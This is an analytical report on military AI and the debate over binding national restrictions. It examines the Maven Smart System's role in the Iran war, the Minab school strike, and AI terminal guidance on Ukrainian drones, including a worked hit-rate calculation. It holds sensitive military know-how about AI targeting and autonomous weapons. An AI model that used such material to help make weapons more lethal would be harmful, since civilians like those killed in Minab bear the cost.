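# Military AI and the pressure against binding national restrictions

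## What is the argument, and what would a binding restriction restrict?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for anything from writing software and sorting intelligence to choosing targets and attacking them. Governments disagree about how far the law should limit it. They also disagree about limits on civilian AI, which matter to armed forces because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Opponents of such limits argue that a country which binds itself while its rivals stay free will fall behind them. The commercial version of this objection is that the country's firms will lose sales, and the military version adds that its armed forces will lose some of their ability to deter or win a war. The strength of the military version depends on which technology a law would restrict, and how.

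### Three kinds of system

Generative AI produces text, code, images or plans in answer to a request. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Some military use is routine. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported on guidance for writing software with AI assistance, which took effect at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) on 8 September 2026. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

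A decision-support system gathers data and recommends actions, such as targets to strike, while a person formally decides. For example, software might go through drone footage, mark a vehicle as a likely missile launcher and suggest which battery should fire at it, and an officer would then say yes or no. The Pentagon uses a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System. Such systems can include a language model, so they overlap with generative AI, which is defined by what the software produces rather than what it is used for.

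An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is an air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software without AI. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy classifies weapons by the role of the operator, who may pick the targets ("in the loop"), monitor the attack and be able to halt it ("on the loop"), or do neither ("out of the loop").

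Whether a system advises or attacks affects what can go wrong. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, listing targets and choosing the means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission itself, whereas commanders use decision-support systems in several phases. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, people may die at once, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, somebody still has to act on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the line can blur in practice, because an officer who trusts the software too much may passively approve whatever it recommends. A ban on autonomous weapons would still leave that officer's system legal.

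### Four kinds of restriction

A binding restriction is an enforceable legal rule that forbids or sets conditions on building or using AI. Four kinds come up in the debate, and they bind different people.

The bluntest restriction is a ban on a class of weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the United States to prohibit some autonomous weapons in national law and regulate the rest. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but a country that calls for a ban isn't bound by one until it has a statute or a treaty. The United States opposes a ban, and its policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to many news reports.

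A legislature can instead let the armed forces keep a technology and set conditions on its use. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried this in its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise the systems it covers and shut them down, the systems to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon's testers to try them against adversaries who adapt. The draft would forbid any use of AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its conditions don't amount to a general ban. Those were the terms in June, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

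The Pentagon already has a similar rule of its own, Directive 3000.09. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for "urgent military need". The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it grants a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), but the directive itself is still a policy that the department can rewrite. The Senate draft would put the review into statute.

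On paper, laws on civilian general-purpose models apply to developers, not soldiers. California and New York have enacted reporting requirements for frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI in interstate and foreign commerce. Such laws may include a military exemption, a clause that excludes military or national-security uses, but they may still affect armed forces that buy their models from civilian firms.

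The last kind of restriction is a licence, which requires a developer to get the state's permission before it builds or releases a frontier model, or a pause, which requires it to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the stricter option, a pause, in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until Congress has written federal safety rules, according to MeriTalk.

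Voluntary commitments can read much like any of these, but a government or firm can drop them without breaking the law. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and in doing so none of them gave up a weapon it could legally build. In practice, the line between voluntary and binding is less clear. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a "voluntary framework" for review, and Just Security noted that a compulsory one would have needed statutory authority. Yet *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in the same month the administration forced the AI company Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center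 for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. For the military argument, the relevant test is whether developers can refuse in practice, because pressure they cannot resist delays a model as surely as a statute would.

A supplier may also restrict military use by contract, selling the Pentagon an AI model on condition that nobody uses it for certain purposes. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over such terms in February 2026. A contract binds only those who sign it, so if the Pentagon dislikes one company's conditions, it can look for another supplier. An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

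### The argument in premises

Politicians seldom set the argument out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. AI adds materially to military capability, meaning what armed forces can do in practice.
2. The restriction would reduce or delay that capability.
3. Rivals will not restrict themselves to match.
4. The resulting gap matters for security and is hard to close.
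5. So restricting alone, that is, adopting a binding restriction that rivals have not adopted, costs a state capability as well as market share.

Several senior American politicians accept some version of this argument. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon rests on the maxim that "speed wins". Senator Ted Cruz wants the country to out-innovate China without burdening developers with European-style regulation. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, worries that 1,200 different state laws could make the country lose the race (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, accepts at least the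 part about the stakes, and has said that a country behind China on AI will be behind militarily too.

Among those who dispute the argument, the law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that the competition has a finish line. Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even on security grounds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that firms use the arms-race story to resist regulation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that racing makes firms and states cut corners on safety.

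Each premise needs different evidence. The ideal test of whether AI adds materially to capability would compare outcomes, such as targets destroyed and soldiers lost, between units that fight with AI and similar units that fight without it. Processing speed alone proves little, since a headquarters that finds targets ten times faster gains nothing if it has no shells to fire at them. Clean comparisons are rarely possible in war, so exercises and tests have to substitute. Much of what governments offer is weaker still. An American white paper of 2018, for instance, explained how automated targeting can allow more accurate strikes with less harm to civilians. The explanation describes a plausible mechanism, and it came from a government that wanted to keep its options open.

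Whether a restriction reduces or delays capability depends heavily on which of the four kinds it is. A ban on a weapon that no commander wants does neither. The Senate draft's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" repeats words already in Directive 3000.09, so that clause alone restricts little, though the added duties on shutdown and record-keeping may lengthen design somewhat. The effect of civilian laws depends on how much of their burden reaches the armed forces. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so integrated that they are often functionally identical, which suggests that a rule aimed at one could easily affect the other. Useful evidence would include compliance costs, release dates and procurement records. Abiri expects regulation to slow development only slightly, or even speed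 it up, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for developers. But much of the research behind that view concerns environmental regulation, such as rules on car emissions, and its findings are hard to extend to frontier models and harder still to extend to armies.

The premise about rivals depends on how a rival would respond if another state restricted itself first. The rival's present laws and deployments are only part of the evidence for this. Past negotiations and past cases of one-sided restraint also bear on it, as does verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping to a rule. The prediction can also be partly self-fulfilling. American officials have stated that competitors' choices may compel the United States to build lethal autonomous weapons. If Chinese planners reason the same way about America, neither side will restrict itself first, because each expects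 the other not to follow. But a rival might adopt limits for its own reasons, such as its leaders' distrust of machines they cannot control, and the premise would then be false even without diplomacy.

One of the two claims in premise 4 is that the gap matters. James Fearon, also in the Kreps volume, doubts that even artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people across most kinds of task, would free a state to invade a nuclear-armed peer, since the peer could still retaliate. This is a serious objection to the most dramatic scenarios, but it is much less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons, or for soldiers in a limited war in which neither side would use them.

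The other claim is that the gap is hard to close, and the evidence here concerns how fast knowledge spreads. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those rest on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Military AI plausibly needs both models, whose methods leak, and drones, data and trained crews, which take years to assemble. Leaks are also less help than one might think to a state held back by its own law rather than by a missing idea. It must first repeal the law and then build and train, perhaps with a crisis already under way. The time this takes matters as much as the time needed to copy a rival's methods.

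Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a restriction would reduce military capability, which legislatures regularly accept, for example when they cap a defence budget. The conclusion "do not restrict" needs a further premise: that the lost capability outweighs whatever the restriction protects, which may include the reliability of the weapons themselves. Hegseth's strategy explicitly includes this premise in its claim that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI whose goals imperfectly match those of its users. Abiri treats it as a separate assumption, "net strategic benefit", and criticises it more strongly than the others.

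### Lost sales and lost capability

Officials often treat the two losses in the conclusion as one. A country's market share in a technology is its firms' share of world sales. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said of winning the race with China that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). In the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, Sacks defines victory as American companies holding about 80% of the world market in five years.

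When a law reduces firms' market share, they see the lost income in their accounts within months and complain loudly, and a government that regrets the law can amend it and let them compete for the customers again. Lost military capability does not show up in quarterly accounts. An army whose drones cannot find targets once the enemy jams their radio links may look as strong as ever on parade, and its government may discover the weakness only in a crisis or a war, when there is no time to catch up.

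A restriction can also affect sales and military capability differently. A ban on an autonomous weapon that nobody exports could weaken an army while barely reducing sales. Limits on selling frontier models abroad could do the reverse. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits of June 2026 might hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, but the Pentagon can still use a model that foreigners can't buy. Over a longer period, sales may increase capability, because income pays for research. Krishnan relies on that link in defending exports of American chips to China, arguing that they deprive Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, of revenue and so slow its progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that the same chips improve Chinese models. They disagree about how sales affect capability, a question that requires treating the two separately. Rhodium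 Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* scores supply share and technological capability separately at each layer of the industry, which would at least let readers check whether the two rise and fall together.

A gap in military capability is harder to observe from outside. Sarah Kreps expects states to be deeply uncertain for a long time about what their rivals' AI can do, and fears they will miscalculate. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a government's fear of a gap that doesn't exist could still provoke an attack.

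## What does generative AI add to military operations?

The argument assumes that AI adds materially to military capability. For generative AI, most of the public evidence comes from the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that helped American forces choose targets in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. But a language model is only one of several kinds of software in Maven, and most of the well-known figures describe the whole system, which makes it hard to tell from them how much the language model contributes.

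The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place and now supplies the system.

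### One target from start to finish

Suppose an Iranian crew drives a missile launcher out of a shed. Data about it may come from a drone's camera, a radar satellite and an intercepted radio call, and Maven puts it all on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Combining the data may account for much of the gain. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

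Next, computer-vision models search the video and satellite pictures for anything that looks like a launcher and draw a yellow box around each candidate. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, the software also gives each candidate a confidence score. An analyst then checks the labels and can reject any that are wrong, such as a box around a fuel truck.

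Once a person has confirmed the launcher as a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. Maven also proposes the munition and the direction of attack (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An officer compares the options and either orders the strike on the same screen or sends the file to someone more senior. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

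After the strike, the drones and satellites look again. If the launcher survived, it can go back on the list.

Palantir's documents and the Pentagon's demonstrations present the process this way, but wartime practice may differ. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists further tasks that AI tools perform in targeting, such as estimating the harm to nearby civilians. It cautions that the degree of human oversight over these functions in Iran remains unclear.

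### What the language model does

Finding the launcher requires computer vision, and pairing it with a missile requires an ordinary ranking algorithm. Maven could therefore run the whole cycle without generative AI, and for years it had no frontier model. American forces began using Maven's computer vision in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, about seven years before Palantir connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Maven still used Claude when the Iran war began, though the Pentagon was by then in a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms and was looking for replacements.

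The model helps mainly with the steps between detection and decision. Officers can question it in ordinary English instead of searching menus and databases. Klare reports that commanders can have the combined system list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government, described two more uses to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on the project. A language model can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and it can help analysts work out what an enemy intends and draft possible responses.

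Some of the work generative AI does for militaries is clerical. Before American officers share intelligence with an ally, they must check that disclosure rules allow it, which is notoriously slow. Maven includes a tool for this check, with a policy library that runs on a language model. If the tool speeds this up, an ally may receive a warning in time to act on it.

The model probably comes closest to the decision itself when it ranks targets. An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture underneath it, but strategic importance is a judgement, so a ranking can't be checked that way. An officer with forty targets and little time will tend to start at the top of the list. Most public accounts describe what the software can do rather than what officers in Iran asked it to do. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed features the company was still planning.

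### How much faster?

In the 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the cell matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell handled time-critical targets, which must be hit before they move or hide.

If that is even roughly right, the reduction in staff is enormous. It would matter even if nobody fired a shot faster, because the other 1,980 people could do something else. But the two cells worked twenty years apart, one in an exercise and the other in a war, and sensors and communications improved a great deal in between. Frontier language models probably contributed little or nothing to the hundredfold reduction, because Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks, and Palantir announced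 the partnership that brought Claude there only in November 2024.

Only one figure isolates the language model's contribution. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase. It isn't clear what the official was timing, or whether the second gain multiplies the first, which would make targeting fifty times faster. The figures are an estimate from an official whose agency helped run the programme, not the result of a published test.

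The figures from the war count targets struck. Central Command reported about 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House reported more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a similar estimate from CSIS, that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The drop from the first day plausibly has little to do with software, because planners can spend months preparing the opening list but then have to find new targets as they go.

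RUSI's analysts say the United States carried out precision strikes at a faster rate than ever before in its modern history, and that its wide use of AI seemingly made this possible. That inference is reasonable, but the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and Israel was attacking at the same time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on how Maven had performed.

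Decisions may not even have been the bottleneck. After the exercises, according to Vision of Humanity, the new objective was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Yet the busiest day of strikes on record in this war averaged about 42 an hour. One strike can involve several decisions, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that an even faster headquarters would soon have had to wait for aircraft, missiles or worthwhile targets. By July the targets were running short. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that Cooper told the White House the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

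The number of targets struck does not show what the strikes achieved militarily, because it gives the same weight to an air-defence radar and a warehouse and leaves out whether Iran could replace what it lost. American officials suggested, in Klare's account, that speed stopped Iran from rebuilding. In late November, however, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

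Feldstein's criticism is fair, but it applies more to the strategy than to the software. Bombing may have been the wrong way to get what the United States wanted from Iran, and if so, a better targeting system could not have made it work. The same system might be decisive in a different war, such as one against an invasion fleet that has to cross open water within a few days. It is also unclear how the campaign would have gone without Maven, because no comparable American force fought the same enemy without it.

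The Pentagon may be no better able to say what generative AI adds to military operations. Maven is now central to its plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for the plan or tracked its progress.

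All this supports the first premise for Maven as a whole, at least in the limited sense that fewer people can process more targets. The evidence for the language model alone is much weaker. This matters for legislation because a law that delayed the newest frontier models by a year would leave Maven's data feeds, computer vision and weapon rankings in place. The army would lose only what a newer model adds to an older one, and nobody has publicly measured that gain. It could grow as models improve, so the weak evidence about Claude in 2024 is a poor guide to what a better model might add in 2028.

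### Accuracy and the school in Minab

Governments often promise that greater speed will come with greater accuracy. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The study, published by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, and harm rose after its introduction. However, the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so Shabibi could not compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones, and the rise may have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules for approving them. The software was also an early form of computer vision, with no language model.

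Shabibi recounts a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software improved detection but did not prevent a mistake about who was in the vehicle.

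The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, raises the same problem on a far larger scale. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. There is still no final death toll. O'Connor puts it at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 and other counts run to 175.

Investigators largely agree about the data. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard military compound in Iran, but satellite images suggest it had been separate since 2016. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment described by Klare, American intelligence maps still did not show that the building had changed use.

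In the latest official finding, from September 2026, a fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound next door. The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but they did not conclude that the Americans knew they were attacking a school. They wrote that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, and that outdated intelligence was among the most likely explanations (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

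As of 26 November, the United States had published no findings of its own. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported. Hegseth told a reporter on 20 October that the investigation was still under way, according to a transcript by the journalist Rupar (2026).

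AI's role in the attack remains unsettled. In March, officials blamed human error and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. According to Klare's account of the preliminary assessment, the school was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though Klare also calls AI's role unclear. Later press reports, summarised by O'Connor, mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. RUSI's analysts think AI tools almost certainly helped with some stage of the attack, such as tracking the target or choosing the weapon, but they still hold people responsible for the faulty data. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled the target.

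The strike is relevant to what AI adds even if AI played no part in causing it. Maven lets armed forces act faster on whatever is in the database, so an old map there will also produce wrong targets faster. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error". But software might well have found the school in Minab by comparing the target list with public websites and maps, which is tedious for people but easy for a computer. Lewis says that armed forces don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

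### Paperwork, planning and secret networks

Far more people in the Pentagon use generative AI for desk work than for targeting. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that at first offered a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok. By then 1.7 million of the department's 3 million military and civilian staff had used the platform, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Maven has far fewer users. It reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

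The 1.7 million includes everyone who has ever logged in, and Hegseth had ordered all staff to do so. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* quotes an earlier Pentagon announcement that 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. That averages roughly 15 to 75 prompts each, or less than one per working day, though some staff no doubt use it constantly and others probably tried it once.

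The work is mostly routine. A person familiar with OpenAI's side told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and involves a lot of documents, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the department "the world's largest bureaucracy" and expects AI to help with its forms and briefing papers. This could add to military capability indirectly. For example, a squadron would get spare parts sooner if the contract cleared in two weeks instead of ten. But the Pentagon's announcements give numbers of users and prompts, which don't show whether any contract cleared faster.

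The Pentagon also lists "planning" among the uses of ChatGPT on the platform. NOTUS asked whether that includes military operations, intelligence analysis or targeting (*Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*). An official replied that the tools are certified for sensitive unclassified information but did not address those activities.

Operational planning mostly involves secrets, so it needs models on classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purposes include combining data and helping troops make decisions in complex operations. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to operate on those networks, and the announcement did not include user numbers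 for them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that connecting a model to the classified networks takes a lot of work, and that the department could not simply "turn on a few other models" when it wanted to replace Claude. This concern is a more concrete sign of dependence than any user count, because officials would probably not worry about losing a tool they didn't find useful.

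Kahn adds that none of this will have much effect at scale until the Pentagon trains its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

RUSI's analysts also describe uses in logistics, training and translation. The US Defense Logistics Agency reports more than 200 uses of AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment. Many logistics tools are predictive rather than generative, such as software that estimates when an engine will need servicing, so a rule about language models would barely affect them. Language models are better suited to translation, and can sift intercepted messages in several languages much faster than a team of linguists, although data for this work is often sparse and scattered across classified systems.

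One might expect generative AI to matter most in cyber operations, because the work consists largely of reading and writing code. A model that finds a flaw in a program has already done part of the attacker's or defender's job, whereas a target ranked by a model must still be struck by an aircraft or other weapon. There is little public evidence of military use, however. RUSI's analysts say AI could help defend government networks and that the subject deserves closer attention, but they cite no operation in which it made a difference. Michael has praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding, and CSIS raises the possibility that AI agents already write some of Maven's own software, which neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed. Outsiders may not learn much more for some time, because attackers want to reuse the flaws they find and victims seldom want to admit what they lost.

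## What do autonomous weapons add, and what does a required human decision cost?

Autonomous weapons, and the partly autonomous drones that lead up to them, have a clearer combat record than language models, mostly from Ukraine. Armed forces want autonomy because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, some attacks come too fast for a person to answer, and one person cannot steer many drones at once. A law that requires a human decision affects these problems very differently, so the military disadvantage it creates depends on exactly what the human has to do and when.

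### Jamming in Ukraine

The typical attack drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot watches the video and steers by radio until the drone hits something. Jammers drown out the signal with radio noise, and hills or distance can also block it. The signal is often worst on the last stretch, because the drone is then low and close to the jammers that protect its target. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, and jamming has caused thousands to crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

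With terminal guidance, a drone does not need a radio link for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies it to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. A small computer on the drone then tracks the vehicle in the camera's picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes related software for the journey, which compares the roads and rivers below the drone with stored satellite images to navigate without GPS.

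In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described attacking what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said the strike would have been impossible without the extra AI guidance. The website Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that fly further behind the front.

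The Hornet is an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source was anonymous and gave no hit rate, so the figure shows how heavily Ukraine relies on the technology but not how well it works. Still, an army this short of money and people would probably not keep using thousands of drones that seldom hit anything.

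Most public hit rates come from sellers. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law advertises that its TFL-1 guidance module allows up to four times as many successful strikes as an operator achieves without it. The module costs about $50, and more than 30 Ukrainian formations use it. Independent analysts are more useful on how much these drones do by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI helps with recognising targets, tracking them and navigating, but that the systems typically don't find, select and attack a target entirely on their own.

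Russia's V2U drone may be an exception. It can reportedly do all three without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), and Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. It is hard to tell whether a drone is autonomous partly because a film of an explosion looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target.

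A drone may also be able to do more than its users allow. Janes, the defence-intelligence company that published Rozouvan's report, lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. But a Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's long-range drones fly pre-programmed routes. If an officer picks a fuel depot and a drone flies there by itself the next day, the officer has still chosen the target.

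### How many drones does a hit take?

Simple arithmetic shows where the benefit of terminal guidance comes from, and how much of it would survive a rule on human control:

drones per hit = 1 ÷ (chance that the link lasts as long as the drone needs it × chance of a hit if it does)

A piloted drone needs its link to the pilot until impact. With terminal guidance, a drone needs that link only until the pilot has marked the target. A drone that picks its own target needs no link, but its software may waste the attack on a decoy or a burnt-out wreck that a pilot would have recognised.

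Suppose jamming is heavy around the target, so on 75% of flights the link lasts until the pilot marks the target, but on only 30% it lasts until impact. Suppose also that the pilot and the guidance software each hit 60% of the time when the link lasts long enough. The piloted drone then hits on 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of its flights, and the army needs 5.6 drones per hit. The guided drone hits on 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%, and the army needs 2.2.

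All these percentages are assumptions, since neither army has any reason to publish how often its links survive. The table adds two other situations and uses an assumed 40% chance that a drone choosing its own target hits a valid one.

| Situation | Link lasts until marking / until impact | Drones per hit, piloted | Drones per hit, terminal guidance | Drones per hit, drone picks target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
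| Light jamming | 95% / 90% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Heavy jamming near the target | 75% / 30% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Target mostly beyond radio reach | 20% / 5% | 33 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

Under light jamming, guidance barely helps. If the drone costs $500 (another assumption) and the module $50, the army spends about $930 per hit without the module and $960 with it. Under heavy jamming, the module cuts the cost per hit from about $2,800 to $1,200. The saving in people probably matters more. CSIS says a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Under heavy jamming, guidance would let the same crew score two and a half times as many hits with the same number of flights.

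The formula also gives a rough check on the fourfold claim. If the software aims no better than a pilot, a fourfold gain requires a link that is four times as likely to last until marking as until impact, such as 80% against 20%. That is plausible on a badly jammed stretch of front, but it can't be true everywhere. But the software needn't be very good to be worth having. In the heavy-jamming example, it would match the piloted drone even if it hit only 24% of the time.

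Letting the drone pick its own target brings a large gain only where the pilot seldom gets as far as marking one. In the other two situations it does slightly worse than terminal guidance, because the assumed loss in judgement outweighs the benefit of needing no link. Better recognition software would change that. But the formula counts only the loss of a $500 drone when an attack fails, and leaves out the far greater harm if the drone picks a bus or one of its own side's trucks.

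### Attacks too fast for a person

Air defence is the oldest use of autonomy in weapons. Since at least the 1980s, American warships have had a mode in which, once the crew has switched it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the department's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this mode in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

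If missiles flying at 300 metres a second come into view 15 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 50 seconds to stop them. An officer who took ten seconds to check and approve each shot would use all of that time on five missiles, and the sixth would get through, however good the ship's own missiles were. Requiring separate approval for each shot could therefore mean losing the ship and everyone aboard.

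Scharre said that militaries have rarely used these automatic modes in combat and that there have been accidents, including a couple in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces. The combat record is therefore thin, but the basic argument about time doesn't depend on it.

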